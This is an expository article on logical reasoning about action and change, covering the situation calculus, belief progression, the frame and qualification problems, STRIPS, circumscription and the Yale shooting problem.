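# Reasoning about action and change in logic: the situation calculus, action languages, the frame problem and belief update

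## States, actions and beliefs: the basic notions

Reasoning about action and change is a branch of logic and artificial intelligence that describes, in formulas a machine can work with, how actions alter the world and what an agent should believe afterwards. The computer scientist John McCarthy began it in 1963 with the situation calculus, a logical language for statements such as "after the robot opens the door, the door is open". The field deals with questions such as what will happen if a robot takes a certain action, what must have been the case a minute ago given what the robot sees now, and which actions would bring about the result it wants.

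Much of the difficulty in reasoning about action comes from facts that people leave unstated. Opening a door does not move the furniture, but this does not follow in a logical theory unless someone adds it. The frame problem is how to state what actions change without also listing everything they leave unchanged. Another difficulty concerns belief. Someone who thought a lamp was on and finds it off may decide that it has gone out since or that she was wrong all along, and each conclusion requires her to change her beliefs in a different way. Both problems rest on a few basic notions, which can be explained with sets and arrows.

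### Fluents, states and transitions

A fluent is a property of the world whose value can change over time, such as "the door is open" or "the lamp is on". *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) defines a fluent as a function that takes the state of the world at a given moment and returns a value. A fluent whose value is always true or false is called propositional, and nearly all the examples in the field are of this kind.

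A state gives a truth value to every fluent. With two fluents, door and lamp, there are four states: (open, on), (open, off), (closed, on) and (closed, off). A state therefore includes only the details that the chosen fluents cover. McCarthy and Hayes defined a situation more broadly, as "the complete state of the universe at an instant of time", and added that nobody could describe one completely. Ray Reiter, whose version of the situation calculus is now the usual one, later used "situation" to mean a history of the actions performed so far, as distinct from a state, which describes a single moment.

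Actions lead from state to state. Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *Action Languages*, define a transition system as a set of states, the value of each fluent in each state, and a set of triples (s, a, s′), where a triple means that doing action a in state s can result in s′. One can draw it as a graph with a labelled arrow for each triple. Suppose the only action is to press a switch that turns the lamp on if it is off and off if it is on:

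```
(open, on)     <--- press --->   (open, off)
(closed, on)   <--- press --->   (closed, off)
```

No arrow connects the top and bottom rows because the switch does not affect the door.

R_a(s) is the set of states that action a can lead to from s. Here R_press(open, on) contains only (open, off). An action is deterministic in s if R_a(s) has at most one member, nondeterministic if it has several, and not executable in s if the set is empty. If the switch wears out, so that it always turns the lamp off but sometimes fails to turn it on, the drawing gains a loop at each of the two "off" states, and R_press(open, off) becomes {(open, on), (open, off)}.

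Whether an action counts as nondeterministic depends partly on who is modelling it. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, give the example of turning off a computer. To a layman, the action sometimes fails. An expert knows the conditions in which it fails, so for her it is deterministic, with an effect that depends on the state. The worn switch would also become deterministic if the list of fluents included the condition of its contacts. Transition systems also assume that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, not on earlier history. This assumption does not reduce generality, since one can include the relevant history in the state, but doing so increases the number of states.

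### What an agent believes, and how an action changes it

An agent rarely knows which state is the actual one. Her belief state, b, is the set of states she considers possible, and she believes a statement if it is true in every state in b. Suppose she knows that the last person in the room either left the door open and the lamp on, or closed the door and turned the lamp off. Then b = {(open, on), (closed, off)}. She has no opinion on whether the door is open or whether the lamp is on, but she believes that the door is open if and only if the lamp is on. A list of the fluents whose values she knows would omit this belief.

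Progression computes the belief state that results from an action. Follow every arrow labelled a out of every state in b, and collect the states where the arrows end:

prog(b, a) = the union of R_a(s) over all s in b.

If she presses the sound switch without looking at the lamp, (open, on) goes to (open, off) and (closed, off) goes to (closed, on). The new belief state is {(open, off), (closed, on)}. She still doesn't know which of the two states is the actual one, but her beliefs reflect the change, and she now believes that the lamp is on exactly when the door is closed. With the worn switch, the new belief state has three members, because in (closed, off) the lamp can also stay off.

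An agent can reduce her uncertainty by acting, even if she observes nothing. Cimatti and Roveri (2011), in *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, study plans that must work without any new information during execution. Their running example is an old puzzle about a bomb and a toilet. One of two packages contains an armed bomb. Dunking that package in the toilet defuses the bomb, but dunking either package may clog the toilet, and nothing can be dunked again until the toilet is flushed to clear it. The agent knows neither which package holds the bomb nor whether the toilet is clogged, so she starts with four possible states.

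Their solution is to flush, dunk the first package, flush, dunk the second and flush again. The number of states she considers possible starts at 4 and becomes 2, 4, 2, 4 and 2 after the successive actions. Each dunking doubles the number, and each flush halves it because the toilet ends up unclogged whether or not it was clogged before. In both of the final states the bomb is harmless and the toilet is clear, though she never finds out which package held the bomb.

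If the action is not executable in some state s of b, then R_a(s) is empty and adds nothing to the union, so the progression formula drops s even though the agent has not ruled it out. Cimatti and Roveri avoid this by allowing an action only if it is executable in every state of b, and they give the example of someone about to repair an electrical device that may still be live. Hunter and Delgrande (2014), in *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations*, instead assume that a state stays the same if the transition system lists no effect for the action in that state. Either convention is reasonable for deleting a file that may not exist, but the second would be a poor model of the electrical repair.

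### Looking

So far the agent has only acted. If she now looks at the lamp, she can strike out the states that do not fit what she sees. Let S(o) be the set of states compatible with observation o. Filtering combines the two steps, first progression and then observation:

new belief state = prog(b, a) ∩ S(o),

where ∩ keeps only the states that belong to both sets. After the sound switch, prog(b, press) was {(open, off), (closed, on)}. She sees that the lamp is on. One state survives, (closed, on), and so she has found out that the door is closed by looking at a lamp. With the worn switch the same observation leads to the same conclusion. But if she sees the lamp off, both (open, off) and (closed, off) survive, and she is none the wiser about the door.

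Filtering assumes that the observation is reliable and fits at least one state in the agent's belief state. If it fits none, the intersection is empty and she has no belief state left. Some of her earlier beliefs were wrong, and correcting them is the subject of belief revision, which has its own theory.

A physical action, such as pressing a switch without seeing the lamp, changes the world and gives no feedback, so the agent's beliefs afterwards are exactly those she could have worked out beforehand. A sensing action, such as looking at the lamp, leaves the world unchanged (R_a(s) = {s} for every s) and only shrinks the belief state. Most real actions do both, like pressing a switch in full view of the lamp. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues, who call the two kinds "ontic" and "epistemic", hold that every such action splits in a unique way into a purely physical one and a purely sensing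 one, so a theory can treat the two kinds separately. The order of the two parts matters, because in the filtering formula the observation concerns the state *after* the physical change, whereas an action that reads a counter and resets it to zero has to be split with the reading first.

Lobo, Mendez and Taylor, in *Knowledge and the Action Description Language A*, describe sensing and nondeterministic actions as opposites, because sensing adds knowledge while an action such as tossing a coin removes it. That is right, although an action can also add knowledge without sensing, as the flush does in the bomb puzzle. To show why sensing matters, they give the example of a robot that has to replace a halogen bulb without knowing whether the lamp's switch is on. If it is on, the heat will burn out the robot's circuits. Turning the switch doesn't help, because the robot still won't know whether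 it is on. Unlike the bomb puzzle, this problem can't be solved safely by a fixed sequence of actions. The robot has to check the switch, turn it off if it is on, and then replace the bulb.

A planner cannot predict what the robot will see when it makes such a check. Progression by a sensing action therefore yields one belief state for each possible observation, and the plan needs a branch for each. The robot's check yields two belief states, one in which the robot knows that the switch is on and one in which it knows that the switch is off.

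### Working backwards

Planning and explanation both require working backward from a set of states g to the states the agent could have been in just before doing action a. There are two ways to define these earlier states, and they can give different results when a is nondeterministic.

- The states from which a *might* lead into g are those where R_a(s) and g have a member in common. This set is the weak pre-image of g.
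- The states from which a *must* lead into g are those where a is executable and every member of R_a(s) lies in g. This set is the strong pre-image.

With the worn switch, pressing might turn the lamp on from either "off" state, but there is no state from which it must. For the goal "lamp off", pressing might succeed from any of the four states and must succeed from the two "on" states. With the sound switch, the two pre-images of any goal are the same.

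The strong case requires a to be executable. Without this condition, a state s in which the agent cannot do a would count as one from which success is certain, because R_a(s) is empty and so no result falls outside g.

The weak pre-image serves for explanation, such as working out what state the lamp and switch could have been in before, given that the lamp is off and someone has just pressed the switch. It is of little use for planning, which needs the strong pre-image, because an action that might have produced the goal once need not produce it again. Cimatti and Roveri's algorithm starts from the goal of the bomb puzzle, computes strong pre-images, then the strong pre-images of those, and stops when one of the sets covers every state the agent might start in. In the puzzle that happens at the fifth step, which gives the five-action plan. Because the search tries shorter plans before longer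 ones, it returns a shortest plan. If no plan exists, it ends and reports failure. Reiter's successor state axioms allow much the same backward step, called regression, on formulas instead of sets.

### Why tables are not enough

Listing every state is easy when there are four, but it soon becomes impractical because n fluents give 2ⁿ states. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues take a system with 10 light bulbs, which has 1,024 states. A complete table for one switch needs 1,024 rows to record that one bulb changes and the other nine stay as they were. Thirty bulbs would need more than a billion rows. In 1969, McCarthy and Hayes estimated that representing a person's knowledge as the states of an automaton would need something like 2 to the power of 10¹⁰ states, so any workable description had to avoid "mentioning states individually".

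A formula can describe a set of states without listing them. For example, the short formula "bulb 3 is on" is true in 512 states. We build longer formulas from short ones using ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then" and ↔ for "exactly when". The formula p → q is false only where p is true and q is false. First-order logic, the language of the situation calculus, can also describe objects, using ∀x for "for every x" and ∃x for "there is an x". We can write a belief state as a formula too, so the agent's first belief state above is open ↔ on.

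It is natural to describe a switch just as briefly, by saying that it reverses bulb 3 and leaves the other bulbs unchanged. The difficulty is that logic requires the second part to be stated explicitly.

### What follows from what

A conclusion is a logical consequence of some premises if it is true in every model in which all the premises are true. A model is an interpretation of the symbols that determines which formulas are true. For formulas built only from fluents, a model is just a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* traces this definition of consequence to the logician Alfred Tarski in 1936. In the door and lamp example, the premise open ↔ on leaves two of the four states, (open, on) and (closed, off). Adding the premise "on" leaves only (open, on). The door is open in that state, so "open" is a consequence of the two premises together, but not of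 either one alone.

Adding a premise can only rule out models, so a conclusion that was true in all of them is true in all that remain. Classical logic is therefore monotonic, meaning that new premises never remove a conclusion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* explains, this follows directly from the definition of consequence. Similarly, the observation step of filtering can only rule out possible states, so the agent keeps every belief she held just before she looked. Progression, however, can replace beliefs. If the agent believes the lamp is on and presses the working switch, she then believes it is off. This does not conflict with monotonicity, because the two beliefs are about different moments, which are explicit in a careful formula.

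Default reasoning conflicts with classical logic. Someone who left a door open an hour ago and has heard of nothing that would close it concludes that it is still open, but withdraws the conclusion on hearing that there was a strong draught. Classical logic cannot model this. To derive that the door is still open, the reasoner needs a premise that rules out anything that might have closed it, including draughts. The news of the draught contradicts that premise. Contradictory premises have no models, so every statement follows from them vacuously, including that the door is still open. Logics in which a new premise can cancel an old conclusion are called non-monotonic, and one of the main reasons for building them was to express that things stay as they are unless something changes them.

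## The situation calculus and the frame problem, 1963 to 1977

McCarthy wanted a program that would decide what to do by proving things. He called it the Advice Taker because he hoped people could improve its behaviour by telling it new facts instead of rewriting it. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1963) described a program that would draw conclusions from a list of premises and carry out any that were commands. The premises had to include facts about the effects of actions, and no formal language for such facts existed. McCarthy (1963) began to develop one in *Situations, Actions, and Causal Laws*.

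His example was a puzzle about a monkey. Bananas hang from the ceiling out of its reach, and there is a box in the corner. The monkey has to move the box under the bananas, climb onto it and reach up. McCarthy wrote seven axioms about the room and the monkey's abilities, and derived from them that the monkey can ultimately have the bananas. The axiom for climbing is

at(v, u) ∧ climbs(p, v) → cause(at(v, u) ∧ on(p, v)).

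In McCarthy's axiom for climbing, if v is at place u and p climbs v, the result is a situation in which p is on v and v is still at u. Climbing a box does not normally move it, but the monkey can reach the bananas only if the box is still under them, so McCarthy had to state in the axiom that the box stays where it was. He did so without comment. Six years later he and Patrick Hayes named this difficulty the frame problem.

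### Situations and the result function

The 1963 language could say that some later situation would have a certain property, but it had no name for the situation that a particular action produces. McCarthy and Hayes added one. In their version result(p, σ, s) is the situation that results when person p carries out σ, starting in situation s. Their axiom for opening a safe, with x for the safe and k for the key, amounts to

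at(p, x, s) ∧ fits(k, x) ∧ has(p, k, s) → open(x, result(p, opens(x, k), s)).

A formula like this, which gives an action's effects and the conditions under which they occur, is an effect axiom. Later authors usually leave out the person and write do(a, s) for the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. The terms nest for a sequence of actions, so do(move, do(paint, s)) is the situation after painting and then moving.

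McCarthy and Hayes also let σ be a program with loops and tests. One example is to walk 17 blocks south, turn right and keep walking until the street sign reads "Chestnut Street". They showed how to write the claim that this program takes John home from his office as a formula for a machine to prove.

McCarthy and Hayes treated a situation as a complete state of the universe, whereas Reiter later treated it as a history of actions. The earlier definition makes the result function harder to interpret than it looks. For example, someone asked how he would feel tonight if he were going to challenge a friend to a duel tomorrow may answer that he can't imagine the state of mind in which he would do it. No definite state of the universe corresponds to the question. McCarthy and Hayes concluded that the function is defined only in certain representations of the world, not in the world itself, and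 called this a blemish on the formalism.

### What the effect axioms leave out

A small example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* has two actions, painting an object and moving it. For all objects x, colours c, places p and situations s:

(1) colour(x, c, do(paint(x, c), s))

(2) position(x, p, do(move(x, p), s))

In the initial situation S0, object A is red and in the house. Painting it blue produces the situation s1 = do(paint(A, blue), S0), and then moving it to the garden produces s2 = do(move(A, garden), s1).

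Axiom 1 gives colour(A, blue, s1), and axiom 2 gives position(A, garden, s2). The premises do not entail that A is still blue in s2, although anyone would expect it to be. They have a model in which moving an object always turns it green. Both axioms hold in this model, because painting still gives an object the colour of the paint and moving still takes it to its destination. The facts about S0 hold too, but A is green in s2.

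Ruling out the green world takes a frame axiom, and the corresponding one for painting is just as necessary:

(3) colour(x, c, s) → colour(x, c, do(move(y, p), s))

(4) position(x, p, s) → position(x, p, do(paint(y, c), s))

With A for both x and y, axiom 3 leads from colour(A, blue, s1) to colour(A, blue, s2), as desired. Even now the theory is incomplete. If there is a second object, B, nothing says that B keeps its colour when someone paints A. That needs another axiom, with an exception for the painted object:

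(5) colour(x, c, s) ∧ x ≠ y → colour(x, c, do(paint(y, d), s))

Moving an object requires a similar axiom for the positions of the objects that are not moved. We also cannot derive that A stops being red when it turns blue unless we add a law that nothing has two colours at once.

McCarthy and Hayes estimated that with n actions and m fluents one might have to write down mn such conditions. The exact number is slightly lower, because each action usually changes some fluents. If there are 100 actions and 500 fluents, and each action changes three fluents, there are 300 effects and 49,700 non-effects. Anyone who adds a fluent has to go back over all 100 actions. The reasoning also becomes longer, because carrying a fact to the end of a ten-step plan can take up to ten inferences.

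### The telephone

McCarthy and Hayes ran into the frame problem while trying to prove that a person p can get into conversation with a person q by looking up q's number and dialling it. Their premises were that p has a telephone book and a telephone, that q is listed and at home, that looking up a number gives p the number, and that dialling the right number of someone who is at home starts a conversation. The proof failed because the premises did not imply that q was still at home, or that p still had the telephone, after p looked up the number.

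They repaired it by adding to the axiom for looking up a number the conditions that people stay where they are and that p keeps what he has. McCarthy had done much the same with the monkey's box. They called their addition "quite ad hoc", and in their section on the frame problem they describe it as the hypothesis that someone with a telephone "still has it after looking up a number in the telephone book".

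McCarthy and Hayes suggested three remedies but worked out none of them fully. One was to attach the fluents to a "frame" and describe an action by naming the fluents it changes, assuming that the others stay the same. Programming languages already work this way. The instruction location(p) := y changes one variable, and the programmer need not add that the others keep their values. McCarthy and Hayes noticed a weakness in this approach, which is that fluents that change independently in some circumstances depend on each other in others.

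Another remedy used the operators *normally*, *consistent* and *probably*. From "normally Φ" and "Φ is consistent with everything stated so far", the program could infer "probably Φ". Given that dialling normally leads to a conversation, it could infer that a conversation would probably follow, unless another premise, such as that the telephone system is down, ruled this out. However, no general procedure can check consistency in first-order logic. McCarthy and Hayes warned that these ideas were "very tentative and may prove useless".

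They took the last suggestion from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's work on counterfactuals. The reasoner assumes that every fluent carries over to the new situation, adds the effects of the action, and, if the result is contradictory, uses Rescher's method to remove statements until it is consistent. The removed statements are the ones that the action changed. They did not pursue this, though theories of belief update later returned to a similar idea.

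### Planning as proof

McCarthy and Hayes separated two questions: how to represent facts about the world so that the solution to a problem follows from them, and how a program can find that solution. Their paper addressed only the first. Cordell Green, at the Stanford Research Institute, tried to handle both with a single program, a theorem prover called QA3.

Green's *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (1969) treats an action as a function from states to states, as in the situation calculus. Suppose an object is at b in state s1 and, by the axioms, a robot can push it from b to c and from c to d. To find a way to get the object to d, one proves that there is a state s in which the object is at d. If the proof has to construct such a state, the term for that state is the plan.

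QA3 works by contradiction. It starts from the negation of the theorem, with a marker attached to collect the answer, and the steps are as follows:

1. For any s, either the object is not at d in s, or s is an answer.
2. By the axiom for pushing from c to d: either the object is not at c in s, or push(c, d, s) is an answer.
3. By the axiom for pushing from b to c: either the object is not at b in s, or push(c, d, push(b, c, s)) is an answer.
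4. The object is at b in s1, so push(c, d, push(b, c, s1)) is an answer.

Read from the inside out, the term means "push from b to c, then from c to d". The same program solved the monkey puzzle and the three-disc Tower of Hanoi, although it found no solution with several users' axioms for the latter.

A proof that a plan exists does not always provide a plan. In another of Green's examples, action i leads from the start to one of two places, but it is unknown which. Action j reaches the goal from one place and action k from the other. QA3 can prove the goal reachable, but its answer is "i then j, or i then k", which nobody can carry out. Green added a test and a conditional function, and the answer became a usable program that does i, checks the location, and then does j or k accordingly.

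The frame problem was harder to deal with. Green pointed out that if many facts matter at each state, the prover has to prove them all again at every state of every plan it considers. For his institute's robot he wrote one axiom saying that any object other than the one pushed stays where it is, and let a fast special routine check whether two objects were the same. The axiom covers all objects at once, but only for one action and one fluent, and it is false if the pushed box bumps into another. Green proposed that the robot deal with such errors by pushing, looking at where things have ended up, and planning again.

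### STRIPS

Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson, also at the Stanford Research Institute, were writing a planner for the same robot, called Shakey because its television camera shook so much when it moved. In *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes 1970), they argued that Green's prover mixed two searches that ought to be separate, one through possible states of the world and one through proofs about a single state. They considered the frame axioms a more serious drawback. Their solution was to move the effects of actions out of logic altogether.

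A STRIPS world model is a set of formulas about one state, with no situation argument. ATR(a) means that the robot is at a, and AT(B, b) that box B is at b. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, give each action, or "operator", a precondition and two lists. The *delete list* names formulas that may no longer be true, and the *add list* names the new ones. This is the operator for pushing object k from m to n:

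```
push(k, m, n)
  precondition:  ATR(m) ∧ AT(k, m)
  delete list:   ATR(m), AT(k, m)
  add list:      ATR(n), AT(k, n)
```

To apply it, the program proves the precondition from the current model, removes the formulas on the delete list and puts in those on the add list. If the robot goes from a to b and then pushes box B to d, the models are:

```
start            ATR(a)   AT(B, b)   AT(C, c)
goto(a, b)       ATR(b)   AT(B, b)   AT(C, c)
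push(B, b, d)    ATR(d)   AT(B, d)   AT(C, c)
```

AT(C, c) is in the last line because no operator removed it. In the situation calculus, AT(C, c, s1) and AT(C, c, s2) are different statements, and inferring one from the other requires an axiom. STRIPS has only one formula, which describes whichever state the model currently represents. The work of applying an operator therefore depends mostly on how much changes and hardly at all on how much stays the same.

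Because the lists are fixed, an operator cannot have different effects in different states. A switch that reverses the lamp would need two operators, one for when the lamp is on and one for when it is off. An agent who doesn't know whether the lamp is on can prove neither precondition, so she can use neither operator, even though her new belief state would be easy to compute by progression. The lists also cannot represent an action that could have either of two results.

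Derived formulas are also a problem. A derived formula saying that boxes B1 and B2 are next to each other must be deleted when B1 moves, although the operator for pushing does not mention it. Fikes and Nilsson therefore called some predicates primitive and recorded which primitive formulas each derived formula depends on. With these records, the system can remove outdated conclusions, but it does not add new ones, such as the new position of a spoon lying in a cup that the robot has moved, unless a general law in the model implies them.

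The 1970 rule could also delete general laws, because it removed any formula containing an atom that matched the delete list, including atoms more general than the listed ones. Taken literally, pushing box B would delete the law that an object in one place is not in another, which Fikes and Nilsson give as an example of a useful formula in a world model. They knew that their rule sometimes deleted too much and accepted this to keep the model consistent.

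Because its formulas do not refer to situations, STRIPS also cannot compare two states or express that something has never happened. In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) add that it relied on the assumptions that only one action happens at a time, actions take no time, and nothing changes except through the planned actions. They called their own solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed" and credited Vladimir Lifschitz with later making it precise. STRIPS was nevertheless the basis of most research on automatic planning for many years.

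### Connections and qualifications

Hayes returned to the problem in *The Frame Problem and Related Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), which compares the solutions proposed by then. One divides statements into blocks, such as those about colour and those about position, and specifies which blocks each action can affect. Statements in the other blocks persist. Another records which things are causally connected, so that an action on one thing can change only that thing and those connected to it. Moving a cup then affects the spoon inside it but not the teapot on the shelf.

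Both ideas replace many axioms with a few, and both fit how people think about a room full of objects. But the program still has to establish that the teapot is not connected to the cup before it can conclude that the teapot does not move. Someone has to supply these negative facts, and there are nearly as many of them as there were frame axioms.

In *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), McCarthy named a companion problem, the qualification problem. His example was the puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals have to cross a river in a small boat. The puzzle does not explain how boats work, so a program needs a rule that people who get into a boat and propel it to the other bank will then be on that bank. This rule is false as stated, because a rowboat may leak or have no oars. Adding these conditions does not fully fix the rule, because someone can always think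 of something else that could go wrong.

McCarthy and Hayes had already met the qualification problem in 1969, in their example of making a telephone call. The page with the number may be missing from the book, the entry may have been inked out, or the person at the other end may suddenly have been taken ill. The qualification problem concerns the conditions on the left of the arrow in an effect axiom, while the frame problem concerns the facts that the action leaves unchanged, which the axiom does not mention. A long list of conditions is tedious to write down, and a program must also prove every condition on it before concluding that it will get across the river, though it usually has no information about the state of the boat's oarlocks. McCarthy thought that the frame problem might be a special case of the qualification problem, so that a good solution to the qualification problem would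 also solve the frame problem.

### The law of inertia

What people seem to rely on, instead of thousands of frame axioms, is a single default, the law of inertia: a fluent keeps its value unless something changes it. One can try to write it as an ordinary formula:

holds(f, s) ∧ ¬changes(a, f, s) → holds(f, do(a, s)).

This is true and takes one line, but it doesn't help with the painted object. To conclude that A is still blue in the garden, we must first prove that moving A did not change its colour. We can't prove that merely from the lack of an axiom stating that it did. The world where moving turns things green still satisfies the new formula, because moving does change colour there.

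We could add the missing premises one by one, but then we are back to nearly mn axioms. Or we could declare that the known changes are the only ones, for instance that nothing but painting ever changes an object's colour. We can then prove that A is blue in the garden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of moving an object into a pot of paint. As with the draught and the open door, an axiom for this case contradicts the theory as soon as such a move is possible. We then have to rewrite the declaration, and do so again for each exception found later.

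A theory written in this way has to list its exceptions in advance, but the law of inertia has exceptions that nobody has thought of yet. People apply the law anyway, and when they hear about the pot of paint they give up one conclusion and keep the rest. No monotonic logic allows this. STRIPS does, because a longer add or delete list changes the predictions without contradicting anything, but it uses a procedure outside the logic. Doing the same within logic requires a justification for ignoring models such as the green world, which contains a change that no axiom requires. McCarthy later devised circumscription for this kind of purpose. It draws conclusions only from the models with the fewest exceptions.

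## Minimising change and the Yale shooting problem, 1980 to 1994

McCarthy returned to the missionaries and cannibals in *Circumscription* (1980). He imagined giving the puzzle to someone who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't rule one out. If we add that there is no bridge, the person suggests a helicopter, then a winged horse. When we give up and explain the solution, the person objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat.

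People can solve the puzzle without premises that rule all this out, because they assume that the only relevant things are those in the puzzle and those that follow from common knowledge about rivers and boats. McCarthy formalised this assumption as a rule called circumscription, and applied it to the frame problem a few years later.

### Circumscription

To circumscribe a predicate P is to assume that P applies only to the things to which the known facts force it to apply. Let T(P) be a theory that contains P, and T(Φ) the same theory with another property Φ in place of P. Circumscription adds to the theory every formula of the form

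T(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x)).

This means that if Φ satisfies the theory and applies only to things that have P, then only things that satisfy Φ have P. Suppose the theory is block(a) ∧ block(b) ∧ block(c), and Φ(x) is "x is a, b or c". This Φ satisfies the theory and applies only to blocks, so we can conclude that a, b and c are the only blocks. If we later learn block(d), where d is a different object, Φ no longer satisfies the theory and we can't draw that conclusion, so circumscription is non-monotonic.

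The same idea can be stated in terms of models. One model is smaller than another in P if both contain the same objects and agree on every other predicate, but P applies to only some of the things it applies to in the larger model. A minimal model is one with no smaller model. McCarthy proved that whatever follows by circumscription is true in all minimal models.

A theory can have several minimal models. If we know only that a is a block or b is a block, then a is the only block in one minimal model and b is the only block in another. Circumscription then lets us conclude that there is exactly one block, but not which one it is.

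### Inertia as a default

McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, proposed to write defaults with a single predicate Ab, for "abnormal", and to circumscribe that. A bird flies unless it is abnormal in a certain respect, and an ostrich is abnormal in that respect. For actions, the law of inertia becomes the rule that a fluent keeps its value unless it is abnormal for the action:

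¬Ab(f, a, s) → f has the same value in do(a, s) as in s.

Here Ab(f, a, s) means that fluent f is abnormal when a is done in situation s. McCarthy added axioms under which painting an object is abnormal for its colour and moving it is abnormal for its position. In the green world, where moving an object always turns it green, moving is also abnormal for colour. No axiom requires this, so a model with fewer abnormalities exists and the green world is not minimal. It follows, without a frame axiom, that the painted object is still blue in the garden.

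This works only if the models being compared can differ in more than Ab. If they had to agree on the colour of everything in every situation, the green world could not be compared with the ordinary one and would count as minimal. The 1985 version of circumscription therefore lets the user choose which predicates may vary while Ab is minimised.

McCarthy used abnormality for qualifications too. A moved block reaches its destination unless the move is abnormal in another respect, for example because the block is too heavy or has something on top of it. He said that his axioms solved the frame problem for a world of blocks that one can move and paint.

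He also reported a difficulty he had found just before his deadline. In one set of axioms, things normally do not fly, but canaries normally do. Tweety, a canary, could then be abnormal either as a thing that flies or as a canary that doesn't, and circumscription did not determine which. He suggested giving some abnormalities priority over others, but had no general rule for choosing the priorities.

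### Load, wait, shoot

Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, at Yale, tested this method on a very short story. Someone is alive (later authors call him Fred). A gun is loaded, there is a pause, and someone fires the gun at him. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, wrote four axioms, which appear here with "not alive" in place of their separate fact "dead":

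```
(1)  holds(alive, S0)
(2)  holds(loaded, do(load, s))
(3)  holds(loaded, s) → Ab(alive, shoot, s) ∧ ¬holds(alive, do(shoot, s))
(4)  holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, a, s) → holds(f, do(a, s))
```

Axiom 4 is the law of inertia for facts that are true. There is no axiom about waiting, because waiting is supposed to change nothing. Let S1 be the situation after loading, S2 the one after waiting and S3 the one after shooting. Everyone expects Fred to be dead in S3. Two of the models are:

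| Model | S0 | S1, after load | S2, after wait | S3, after shoot | Abnormal in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | alive, unloaded | alive, loaded | alive, loaded | dead, loaded | (alive, shoot, S2) |
| Unloading | alive, unloaded | alive, loaded | alive, unloaded | alive, unloaded | (loaded, wait, S1) |

In the unloading model, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the pause and Fred survives. This model satisfies all four axioms and is minimal, although it looks absurd. By axiom 2 the gun is loaded in S1. If it is still loaded in S2, axiom 3 makes shooting abnormal for Fred's being alive. If it isn't, then by axiom 4 waiting was abnormal for the gun's being loaded. So every model contains at least one of the two abnormalities. Each model in the table contains only one, and neither {(alive, shoot, S2)} nor {(loaded, wait, S1)} is a subset of the other, so both are minimal.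 Circumscription yields only what the two models have in common, so it doesn't determine whether Fred is alive in S3.

Counting abnormalities does not decide between the two models, since each has one. If the bullet also broke a vase behind Fred, the expected model would have two, and the model with the fewest would be the one in which the gun becomes unloaded.

Hanks and McDermott explained that the unwanted model arises because circumscription does not distinguish between assuming normality forwards and backwards in time. If we assume that things are normal at the earliest step, draw the consequences and then move on to the next step, we get the expected model. If we instead start at the last step and assume that the shooting was normal, so that Fred stayed alive, then the gun cannot have been loaded in S2, and the waiting must have unloaded it.

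Hanks and McDermott obtained the same result in two other non-monotonic logics, Reiter's default logic and one that McDermott had helped to design. They also obtained it with a different representation of time. Default logic has rules of the form "if you believe α, and β is consistent with your beliefs, believe γ". Applying as many rules as possible produces an extension, which is a coherent set of beliefs. A theory may have several extensions, and the shooting story has two, which match the two models. Reiter thought of a reasoner as choosing one extension and keeping it until new information forces a change. Hanks and McDermott objected that there is no procedure for isolating an extension, and that the reasoner might in any case choose the one in which Fred survives.

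Researchers already knew that conflicting defaults produce several extensions. In Reiter's standard example, Richard Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, Quakers are normally pacifists, and Republicans normally are not. It seems right to draw no conclusion about whether he is a pacifist. The shooting story was more surprising because its only default conflicts with itself at different times, and because nobody doubts the answer.

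In 1998 Hector Geffner described the fault another way in *Colloquium Actions and Change*, an online discussion held by the journal ETAI. Suppose the reasoner considers only events that have happened. After loading and waiting, she believes that the gun is loaded. The shot then changes her beliefs about the past, because she no longer believes that the gun was loaded a moment earlier, though she has observed nothing new.

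### Preferring later changes

To repair this, Yoav Shoham, also at Yale, proposed chronological minimisation, which builds the direction of time into the preference between models. Of two models that agree on all abnormalities before some moment, it prefers the one with fewer abnormalities at that moment, whatever happens afterwards. The expected model and the unloading model first differ at the waiting step, where only the unloading model has an abnormality. Chronological minimisation therefore prefers the expected model, in which Fred dies.

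Ordinary circumscription cannot express this preference because it compares sets only by inclusion. Shoham devised a new logic to express it, and Vladimir Lifschitz a version of circumscription that minimises Ab for one combination of fluent, action and situation at a time, in an order the user specifies.

Hanks and McDermott thought that chronological minimisation captured their simple notion of persistence, but noticed that it could be wrong in a richer setting. If several years passed between the waiting and the shot, it would be reasonable to suppose the gun was no longer loaded.

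A more damaging objection involves a parked car. Kautz (1986), in *The Logic of Persistence*, gives the example of someone in his office who infers that his car is in the car park because he left it there that morning. Later authors credit Kautz with the sequel, the stolen car problem, in which he returns in the evening and the car is gone. Suppose that he parked at nine and returned at five, and that we represent the day as eight hours of waiting:

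- Plain minimisation leaves eight minimal models, one for each hour in which the car could have disappeared. The conclusion is that somebody took it at some time during the day, which is correct.
- Chronological minimisation prefers the model in which everything stays normal for as long as possible. The conclusion is that the car disappeared between four and five. With a model divided into minutes, it would be between 4:59 and 5:00.

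Nothing in the story supports this. Kautz's own method of handling persistence also orders changes by time, so the objection applies to it too.

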